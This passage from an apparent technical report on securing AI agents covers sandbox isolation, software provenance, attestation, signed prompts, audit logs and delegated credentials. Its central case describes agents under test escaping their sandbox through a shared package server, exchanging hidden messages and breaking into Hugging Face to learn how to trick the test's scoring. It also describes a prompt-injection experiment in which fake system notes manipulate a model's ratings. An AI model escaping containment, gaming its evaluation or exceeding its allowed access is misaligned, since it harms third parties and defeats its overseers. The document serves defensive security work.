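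If the sandboxes can also write to a shared service, it becomes a storage channel between them. The cache in the Cline incident was such a channel because both workflows stored packages in it under the same name (Willison, 2026). On the chatbot platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, some storage persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read files from another user's session.

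Logs can connect sandboxes too. If a second agent with more powerful tools reads the logs of failed test runs, text from a compromised run can reach that agent.

Owners can reduce these risks by making shared services read-only for the sandboxes, giving each sandbox its own credential, and keeping separate caches for jobs with different privileges. In *Arctic-SWE*, for example, the sandboxes can reach only a connection back to the training system and a package proxy that requires a login. The shared network service in the *Beam Model Technical Report* records which sandbox made each request, which helps with investigations but doesn't block requests. Separate caches require downloading and storing the same packages more than once.

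### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, is the main account of what happened.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access, but the containers got their software packages from a shared internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential, which let them write files as well as download them. From May onwards, agents in training runs used the server to leave each other messages, without needing to exploit any software flaw. Agents later found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which gave them internet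 access.

The sandboxes also had weaknesses. On July 9, two agents separately gained superuser access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls blocked one of them when it tried to reach the internet, but it got out through Artifactory instead.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. The agents used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

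The agents also misused an account on another company's service and an application that a customer was running on Modal, though Modal's platform was not compromised. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The agents' only approved outside connection was a source of packages, but they had reached another company's production systems.

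OpenAI had earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. After the agents crashed Artifactory on July 4, OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20.

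To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of its production safeguards: the classifiers that block dangerous cyber tasks, the standing instructions that its products use, and the second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

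The test also put unusual pressure on the agents. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI has not published the prompt it used (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't tell how much the instructions contributed. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way. But the missing safeguards steer or review the model, so turning them on would not have separated the sandboxes from each other.

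OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment and required its sandboxes there to use microVMs. It is also introducing:

- two independent layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster;
- a ban on internet access for high-risk runs, including indirect access through other services;
- stronger isolation for the supporting services that remain, or replacements for them;
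- monitoring of the models' reasoning, with the goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes;
- tools for quickly stopping every run of a given test.

MicroVMs alone would not have closed the route through Artifactory, because a run in a microVM still needs to get packages from somewhere. The ban on indirect access addresses that route more directly. But OpenAI will still let high-risk runs use a service that caches internet content when they need it, so the ban's effectiveness depends partly on how well that service is confined.

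### An ordinary mistake or a new kind of threat

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident should be familiar to a security engineer. OpenAI isolated its agents and then gave all of them access to one component with an internet connection. The shared credential made things worse because many separate containers looked like the same user to Artifactory. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will sometimes escape a sandbox, and they design the surrounding system to limit the damage. On Horatau's account, OpenAI did not. The missed warnings also fit this reading, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance.

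OpenAI's own report concludes more broadly that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can work on many approaches at once, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for whatever holes remain.

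These readings are largely compatible. OpenAI agrees that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, and the design mistake was an ordinary one. The best evidence that something has changed is how quickly the agents exploited the mistake. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. A company that relies on fixing a shared service after each flaw is found may not be able to keep up with agents that search for flaws continuously.

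Filling the package server in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet would have been more reliable than repairing it, because a flaw in Artifactory, known or unknown, would not have given OpenAI's agents that way out. The agents could still have used the server to exchange messages unless each run had its own copy or read-only access. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against trusting a complicated shared service than against isolation in general. It can't show whether Cotra is right about the longer term, because these agents never faced a well-separated environment.

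## Provenance of software: what a signature on a package, tool or skill proves

A company that fills its package server in advance still has to decide which packages to put there, and strangers wrote most of them. Bloom Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Those figures exclude each package's dependencies. Since nobody will read all that code, companies look for evidence of where it came from.

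That evidence can support several different claims about a package:

- **These bytes are unchanged.** A matching hash shows this, if the correct hash came from a trustworthy source.
- **The holder of this key approved them.** A valid signature shows this, as long as nobody has stolen the key.
- **This process built them from that source code.** Build provenance, a signed record of the build, is evidence for this.
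- **They are safe to run.** This doesn't follow from any of the other claims.

npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malware with valid provenance.

### How a package gets its provenance

Build provenance usually comes as an attestation in in-toto, an open format for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which lists files by name and hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. A separate field gives the predicate's type, because the format can also hold the result of a code review or a vulnerability scan.

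For builds, npm uses a predicate from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard. The predicate links the published package to the source code and build steps that produced it (GitHub, *Introducing npm package provenance*, 2023).

Most npm packages with provenance come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows. A release there goes roughly as follows:

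1. GitHub starts the release workflow on a temporary machine and issues it a signed identity token. The token contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch.
2. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to those build details. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
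3. The workflow signs the provenance statement and discards the private key. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, a public ledger designed so that any later change to an entry is detectable.
4. The workflow also identifies itself to npm with a token. If the details match the settings chosen by the package's owner, npm accepts the release. npm calls this trusted publishing.

Because the private key exists only briefly, there is no long-term signing key to steal. People can still verify the signature years later, since the log shows that it was made during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. Owners can search the log for releases in their name that they don't recognise. But Sigstore doesn't inspect the package, so malware can get a log entry too.

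The fourth step replaces long-lived publishing tokens like the one Cline lost. Adoption is incomplete. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* covers only 27 packages, though they were the most downloaded ones. npm can't generate provenance for private repositories or for builds on CircleCI, so a package without provenance isn't necessarily suspicious.

The reliability of the record depends on the build service. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

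| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service also stops builds from influencing each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

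npm's provenance meets L2. At that level, users are trusting every developer who can influence the build. At L3 they mainly have to trust the company that runs the build service.

### Checking one package

Suppose the coding agent wants to install patch-client, a package that Red Hat made for its web console. Version 4.0.3 was genuine. On June 1, 2026, an attacker published version 4.0.4, which contained malware that stole credentials. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* compares the provenance of the two, and the agent's host could make the same comparison:

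| Check | 4.0.3 (genuine) | 4.0.4 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the download's hash match the subject? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the signature and certificate valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service built it? | GitHub Actions | GitHub Actions |
| From which repository? | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients | The same |
| With which workflow file? | ci.yml | The same |
| From which branch? | main | A temporary branch, since deleted |

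If the host's policy requires only valid provenance from the right repository, the host installs the malware. npm's own command for checking signatures also reported the malicious version as verified. If the policy accepts only releases built from the main branch, the host rejects version 4.0.4.

In earlier tests, coding agents were bad at noticing untrustworthy sources, which is a good reason to give this job to the host instead of the model. But somebody has to write down what to expect for each package, and a project may depend on hundreds. It would be less work to compare each new version with the last one and consult a person if the repository, workflow or branch has changed, or if the provenance has disappeared. SLSA also has a format for a signed summary, which a trusted organisation publishes after doing the checking once, so that others need to verify only the summary.

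### Stolen publishing rights

The attack on Red Hat affected 32 packages, and all 96 malicious versions had valid provenance. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attacker had taken over a GitHub account through a malicious VS Code extension.

With that account, the attacker could add temporary branches containing an altered release workflow. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, so it accepted the releases. Proulx (2026) points out in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that Red Hat's protection of its main branch made no difference, because the attacker never touched that branch. An L3 build service would not have stopped the attack either, because the attacker controlled the source code and instructions it used.

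The provenance greatly helped investigators by recording the repository, workflow, branch and commit behind each malicious version. The branches were gone, but SafeDep still retrieved a commit and saw that the attacker had replaced the whole build process with a job that published malware. SafeDep also traced all 32 packages to three repositories.

The record did not show how the attacker got in. The commits had a real Red Hat engineer's name on them, but Git lets people enter any name. Red Hat found the malicious extension through its own investigation. The company also found that none of its products had shipped with a compromised version.

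In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, from their own computers. Those versions had no provenance, so a policy that required it would have blocked them. Trusted publishing therefore protects against stolen tokens, but it makes the GitHub account more valuable to an attacker. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, reports that malware spread across hundreds of packages in August after one account was compromised.

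Publishing rights can also pass to a stranger without theft. Until October 2026, npm identified a trusted repository by its name. If the owner gave up the name, somebody else could register it and might then qualify to publish the package. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed to this flaw, with over 10 million downloads combined. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. npm now ties trust to the repository's permanent identity. The expired domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites was a similar case, because the name was still trusted after its owner had changed.

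### A compromised builder

In about six minutes on May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries. Unit 42, a security research group, describes these as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. They stole credentials from the machines that installed them, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the public advisory, says to treat any such machine as compromised. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

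The flaw resembled Cline's. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outside contributors and shared a cache with the release workflow. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's own account, describes an attempt to separate privileges. The job that ran outsiders' code was supposed to have read-only permissions, but these didn't apply to the cache. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded malicious code from the cache, and that code used the workflow's identity to publish. Adnan Khan, who later reported the Cline flaw, had described this type of weakness in 2024.

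Checking the branch would not have helped, because the malicious versions came from the correct repository, workflow and branch. Some news reports said the packages had L3 provenance, which would mean the highest level had failed. SLSA (2026) disputes this. npm's provenance is only L2, and L3 forbids both the shared cache and the access to signing credentials that the attackers relied on. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the written requirements do cover this case. Moving to L3 on GitHub means using a shared workflow instead of writing one's own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

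The record led to two workflow runs, both of which had failed. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, yet new versions still appeared on npm. An alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes, but TanStack had none. TanStack considers the broken tests lucky, since more careful attackers would have left them working.

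An outside researcher reported the attack less than half an hour after the last malicious release. Removing the packages took longer, because npm doesn't let maintainers delete a package that others depend on. Grafana Labs, one of the affected companies, later confirmed in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

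Another organisation can detect this sort of tampering by rebuilding the package from the same source on its own machines, where the poisoned cache doesn't exist. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes, any difference between the two results is a warning. But many packages aren't reproducible, and somebody has to pay for the second build.

Malware with valid provenance has continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of one package appeared with valid provenance in August. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes another compromised package in September.

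### Malicious authors

Accurate provenance doesn't help much if the author is the attacker. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight packages, published since August 2023, that were malicious by design. Such attackers could use an L3 build service and get an accurate record of how it built their malware. At most, the provenance would link to the source code, which users could then inspect.

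A simple precaution is to wait before installing new versions. A one-day delay would have protected the coding agent from the TanStack releases, because researchers found them quickly. It does much less against a campaign that lasts three years. Delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so the owner needs a way to make exceptions.

### Tools, skills and plugins

Agents load several kinds of outside material besides ordinary packages. Many get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server supplies the host with tools and the descriptions that go into the model's context.

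Some MCP servers are packages that run on the user's machine. For these, npm's provenance covers the code and any tool descriptions inside the package, but it has all the weaknesses described above. Three of the compromised Red Hat packages were MCP servers.

Other MCP servers run on somebody else's machine. The user can't hash the server's code because they never receive it, and a signature on the server's description doesn't cover the program behind it. The operator can replace that program at any time, or make it behave differently for different users. A host can save a hash of the tool descriptions and ask the user to approve them again if they change, which stops changed descriptions from adding new instructions to the context unnoticed. This won't detect a tool that keeps its description but starts copying data to a third party. To detect that, the user would need evidence about the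 running machine, such as a signed statement of what software it has loaded.

The written instructions in a skill are as easy to hash and sign as code, but it is much harder to decide whether they are safe. Malware scanners look for known patterns in code, and a harmful instruction can be an ordinary English sentence. For example, a skill might tell a coding agent to attach the full build log to a public issue whenever a build fails. That is sensible unless the logs contain credentials, which the public issue would then expose, and the skill's reviewer cannot know which kind of project will use it. An instruction's effect also depends on the model, its tools and the rest of its context. If a skill directs the agent to a web page for further instructions, the signature covers the link but not the page's contents.

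Skills are far less protected than packages. Niu and colleagues list code signing, review and sandboxing as missing from public skill marketplaces, although individual platforms may have some of these. OpenClaw's plugins are npm packages, so they can have provenance, but OpenClaw doesn't require a signature when it loads them. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that involved more than 824 malicious skills, and Cisco's finding that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. Most of those vulnerable skills may be the result of careless work, which a signature wouldn't fix.

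Zou and colleagues propose that distributors sign a manifest for every skill and that tool providers sign one for every tool. Each manifest would be tied to one agent's identity, so another agent couldn't reuse it. Anyone dealing with the agent could check who issued the manifest, whether it was current, and whether it listed permissions the agent wasn't allowed. The proposal has not yet been tested. A distributor's signature adds little if the distributor signs everything. Comparing permissions seems the most useful part, because it could limit the damage from a skill nobody has read closely, provided the host enforces the limits.

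### Verification that nobody performed

Some failures occur even though the evidence needed to prevent them is available. In Plugin4Shell, coding agents never checked plugins against their recorded hashes. In the Red Hat compromise, neither npm nor its usual verification tool checked the branch in the signed record.

Registry checks protect even users who never set up a policy. npm now scans packages for malware before making them available. It also offers staged publishing, which lets an automated workflow upload a release but requires a maintainer to approve it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can't approve a release until the scan is complete. Approval requires two-factor authentication, and the workflow can't use its own identity token to approve a release. Staged publishing would have stopped the TanStack and Red Hat releases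 from going straight to the public, unless a maintainer had approved them by mistake.

Staging is the default for new trusted publishing configurations, but those created before May 20, 2026 kept direct publishing. A package can have up to ten configurations, and npm accepts a release that matches any one of them. A forgotten old configuration can therefore let a release skip the approval step.

With staging, the coding agent could prepare a release but couldn't publish it alone. The malware scan would probably miss a weakened security check, so the maintainer would have to notice it.

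## Attesting the running system: environments, prompts and action records

Build provenance is little help with a remote MCP server, because the user never receives the server's code. Even for software a company installs itself, provenance covers only the file before it runs. Signatures can also cover a running machine, the text in a model's context, and the log of an agent's actions.

### How a machine shows what it has loaded

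In remote attestation, a computer sends signed evidence about the software it has loaded to another computer. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three main roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send the attester confidential data.

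Suppose the coding agent needs a code-search tool that runs on another company's server. The agent's owner will send source code only to a server running a version of the tool that the owner has reviewed. The check might go like this:

1. The server starts from a small program in read-only memory. This program measures the bootloader, usually by computing its hash, and stores the result where the bootloader can't change it. It then starts the bootloader.
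2. The bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel does the same for the search tool.
3. The agent's host sends the server a new random number. The server signs this number and the measurements with a key that its hardware protects. The number shows that the evidence isn't an old copy.
4. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer. It also compares the measurements with reference values, such as the hashes of approved versions.
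5. The verifier returns a signed result, and the host decides whether to send the source code.

In the first part of this process, called measured boot, each layer measures the next before starting it, because a malicious kernel that measured itself could report the hash of a genuine one. Measured boot doesn't stop a malicious kernel from starting, but the kernel's hash will be in the evidence and the verifier can reject it. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

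After a normal measured boot, the server's owner may still be able to read or change the tool's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a program or virtual machine and blocks access from the rest of the computer, including the operating system's kernel. This is the reverse of a sandbox, which protects the machine from the program inside it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing provides similar protection for graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models.

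A TEE can also sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. A model that uses both kinds of chip needs two attestation checks. Intel describes a system that uses its own verification service alongside NVIDIA's. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, NVIDIA's service fetches the reference measurements, checks the signatures on them and on the evidence, compares the two, and returns a signed result.

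A mismatch can occur without an attack. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels and keep working, but this changes their physical measurements. Older drivers didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so healthy GPUs failed attestation.

### Why a prompt injection leaves the measurements unchanged

Suppose the coding agent itself runs in a TEE, and the measurements cover its host program, standing instructions and list of tools. The verifier finds that everything matches. An hour later, the agent reads a malicious bug report and triggers a release. A second check at that point would still pass, because the report entered memory as data after the measurements and did not change the agent's code or configuration. The approved software is still running, but it includes a model that malicious text can manipulate.

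The host could add a hash of everything the model has read, since Birkholz and colleagues allow evidence to include more than measurements of code. But the verifier would have no reference value to compare it with when the input is new, such as a bug report that a stranger has just written. The hash could later confirm which report the agent had read, but not whether the report was harmless.

Measurements taken at start-up also miss an attacker who exploits a flaw in the host program while it is running. The attacker can change what the program does in memory without changing the file that the kernel measured.

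Attestation is more useful for controlling which machines get access. If a package registry required fresh attestation with every release, a stolen token like Cline's would not be enough to publish from the thief's own computer. An altered host program would fail the check too.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that involve placing a small device between a server's processor and its memory. All three exploit the deterministic encryption that server chips use for memory, in which the same data encrypted with the same key always gives the same result. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that stronger encryption would seriously slow servers with terabytes of memory.

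| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of the device | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and privileged access to its software | Under €50 | The ability to read and change memory that SGX protects; SEV-SNP is also affected |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
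| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with the newer DDR5 memory, and control of its kernel | Under $1,000 | Keys for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and secret keys from virtual machines under SEV-SNP |

The low cost matters because TEE users have often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access, and says the attack leaves no trace.

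Stealing an attestation key does the most damage because the key works on other machines. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without protection. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so accepting only patched machines would not have helped. They also ran AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

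In another test, Chuang and colleagues passed off the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence must be tied to the environment it describes, so that nobody can substitute evidence from a more trustworthy one. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine.

The chipmakers replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, though it said an integrity feature on its newer chips adds some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on DDR5 servers in *TEE.fail* (2025). It also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption on current chips. AMD planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its advisories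 *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk.

A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access, which AMD fixed even though it also considered that flaw out of scope. The flaw was in firmware, which is much easier to change than the memory encryption in a chip.

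Moore, founder of the security company RunZero, told Goodin it was surprising that the chipmakers exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Whether the exclusion matters depends on whom the user is worried about. If the coding agent runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, an attacker would have to get a device past the provider's staff and security, or be one of the staff, which is a fairly strong barrier. But the code-search tool runs on a server whose operator can open the case at any time, and the operator is the person the attestation is supposed to check. Default TEE attestation is now weak evidence for servers that strangers control, because a dishonest operator with a stolen key could present valid evidence for the reviewed tool while running a version that copies the source code.

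One remedy is to accept only specific machines known to be in secure places. Birkholz and colleagues had already described this option and gave physical attacks as a reason for it. Secret Network, a blockchain service, switched to a list of known machines and stopped accepting new ones. Other services are adding checks that a server is in a recognised cloud data centre. These measures make the attacks much harder, but users must again trust whoever runs the building, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

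Some attacks don't need physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from a TDX virtual machine by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, so protection depends partly on how carefully each customer writes its programs.

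### Signed prompts

A TEE does nothing to separate the user's instructions from outside text in the model's context. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, tries to do this with signatures. The application wraps each segment of a prompt in tags that give its type and a trust rating, and optionally its source and the time. It then computes a signature σ for the segment:

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

C is the segment's text, M is the information in the tags, and ‖ joins the two. H is the hash function SHA-256, and SK is the private signing key. A gateway checks all the signatures before the prompt goes to the model and rejects the whole prompt if any check fails. The model doesn't check signatures, but it is instructed to treat any text rated untrusted as data and never to follow commands in it.

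Peh tested this on a simple task, having a model rate restaurants from written reviews. Half the reviews ended with a fake system note telling the model to give an impossibly high rating. Without fences, the attack worked in 119 of 150 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 141 of 150 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both. With fences, the attack failed in all 300 attempts. Signing and checking took about 2 milliseconds per request, a negligible part of the total time.

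This doesn't show that the signatures helped. Unlike the ordinary prompts, the fenced ones had tags, signatures and an explicit warning to ignore commands in untrusted text. The injected notes in these 300 attempts didn't try to forge a tag, so the signature check had no forgeries to detect. Unsigned tags with the same warning might have worked just as well, but Peh didn't test them. Peh also used only one task and one style of injection, didn't adapt the attacks to the defence, and doesn't report whether the fenced models still rated honest reviews correctly. Peh calls the results a proof of concept.

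Peh tested the signatures separately, with a single attempt to close the untrusted segment early and open a fake trusted one. The gateway rejected the prompt because the signature was invalid. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it should keep working as long as the key stays secret and the gateway has no bugs. If one program assembles the whole prompt, it could get much the same protection by escaping tag characters in outside text. Signatures are more useful when text passes through several databases and services on its way to the prompt, because any of them might change a label.

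The gateway can guarantee that an "untrusted" label is authentic, but not that the model will heed it, because the model's response to the label depends on training and probability, like its response to any other text. Peh acknowledges that current models may still follow instructions in untrusted segments and hopes that developers will train future models to respect fences. Training would probably make violations rarer, but the label still wouldn't be an access control. In CaMeL, by contrast, ordinary code reads the labels and can refuse a tool call regardless of the model's output.

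Somebody also has to choose the labels. Peh's guidance lists authoritative database records as a trusted source, but a database can contain text that a stranger submitted, as in the multi-agent attack on CaMeL. If the application labels such a record as trusted, the signature will preserve the wrong label. The coding agent's notes may also contain an injection if they summarize a malicious bug report, so the host should label those notes as untrusted even though the company's own agent wrote them.

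### Records of what an agent did

If an injection gets through anyway, the company will want to know what the agent did. There is little research on this, and only one of the 39 papers Rashidi sorted was mainly about recording and auditing what agents execute. But the basic techniques are much older than agents and don't depend on how a model works.

A log is hash-linked if each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

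hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i and hᵢ is its hash. Suppose entry 41 records that the coding agent read a bug report, entry 42 that it ran the tests, and entry 43 that it triggered a release. If someone later edits entry 41 to hide which report the agent read, h₄₁ changes, and so do h₄₂ and h₄₃. Anyone who saved the original h₄₃ can detect the edit.

Chaining log entries by hash offers little protection unless a copy of the latest hash is saved elsewhere, because an attacker who controls the log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. An attacker can also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter log that is still consistent. The logging program should therefore send its latest hash to a separate system at short intervals. It can also sign the hash to show who issued it. If the signing key is replaced often and the old one destroyed, someone who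 steals today's key can't re-sign last week's entries.

All of this protects a record from later changes, but the record may have been false when the program wrote it. Each Git commit includes the hash of its parent, but this did not prevent the misleading author name on the malicious Red Hat commits, because Git hashes whatever name someone enters. The forged TEE attestations have the same problem. Their signatures are valid and nobody has altered them, but their statements were false from the start.

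The chance of a false entry depends largely on who holds the signing key:

| Holder of the key | What a valid signature shows | What may still be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Something with access to that process signed the entry | Anything, if the process is compromised |
| The host program, outside the sandbox | The host handled this tool call | What the command did inside the sandbox |
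| The service that receives the request | The service acknowledges the request and reports a result | Why the agent made the request |

A compromised agent that holds its own key can sign a false account of its actions or leave some of them out. Moving the key to a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder to steal, but if the TEE signs whatever the agent sends it, the agent can still get a false record signed. It is better for a component to sign only what it has observed itself. The host is well placed to record tool calls, as long as the agent can't compromise it.

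A receipt is a signed statement from the receiving service. For the coding agent, the release service could sign a receipt with the hash of the package, the time and the credential the agent used. The company can compare these receipts with the host's log, and a release that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. The malicious TanStack releases would have stood out in this comparison, because the workflow had skipped its normal publishing step. A compromised service could still issue a false receipt.

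If the log includes what the model read as well as what it did, investigators can trace a bad release back to the bug reports in the agent's context, then find every other session where an agent read any of them. This narrows down the possible causes but doesn't prove which text influenced the model. The log also has to distinguish between agents. In the OpenAI incident, the agents shared a credential, so even a perfectly preserved list of Artifactory logins could not have shown which agent had logged in.

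Keeping everything the model reads creates a large store of source code, and possibly customer data, that would be valuable to an attacker. The company can put only hashes in the main log and keep the text under tighter access controls. But if it deletes the text, it can use the hashes only to verify copies that someone else has kept.

A record doesn't prevent the action it describes. The host can log a malicious release accurately, sign the entry and send the release anyway. Monitoring software can raise an alarm as entries arrive, but someone has to respond in time, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on June 27. The prospect of being caught may deter an employee, but probably not a stranger who filed a bug report from a throwaway account.

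Preventing an action requires checking it before it happens. Rashidi describes a system called Open Agent Passport that applies a fixed policy before each tool call. With a strict policy, it cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised the system itself. Another design in Rashidi's survey groups an agent's actions into units that the sandbox can undo, and every rollback in its own tests succeeded. Rollback works well for files in a sandbox, but it can't undo a release that users have already installed.

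## Delegation chains: passing on authority that can only shrink

The release service can refuse a bad release only if the request contains something it can check. The easiest credential to give the coding agent is the maintainer's own access token, but that leaves the service very little to check.

A request with the maintainer's token looks the same whether the maintainer or the agent sent it, so the service logs everything the agent does under the maintainer's name. The token also allows everything the maintainer may do, including publishing releases, although fixing a crash only requires editing a branch and running tests. If the agent gives a sub-agent the same token to run the tests, the sub-agent can publish a release even though it runs strangers' code. Each further agent that receives the token gets the same full authority and adds another place from which the token can be stolen.

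Many companies run agents roughly this way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. In the rest, agents use shared API keys (45.6%) or credentials inherited from a person.

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates its user, a service that receives the token can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the user. Attenuation means narrowing the authority in a grant as it is passed on, so that no later holder can widen it. If a company uses delegation without attenuation, its logs will be accurate, but every holder in the chain will still have full authority.

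### Token exchange and the list of earlier actors

OAuth is the framework behind most screens that ask a user to let an app into an account. An authorization server issues access tokens, and each token has a scope, which is a list of permissions. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. For the sub-agent that runs the tests, it could work like this:

1. The sub-agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the maintainer, and an actor token, which represents the sub-agent. It also names the service it needs to call and the scope it is asking for.
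2. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
3. The server returns a new token with the maintainer as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor. The new token can have a narrower scope and a short life. In one of the standard's examples it lasts a minute.

If the request contains no actor token, the result can only be impersonation.

The actor field can contain another actor field, so the new token can list the sub-agent and, nested within that entry, the coding agent. But under the standard, services must base their decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the coding agent here, are "informational only".

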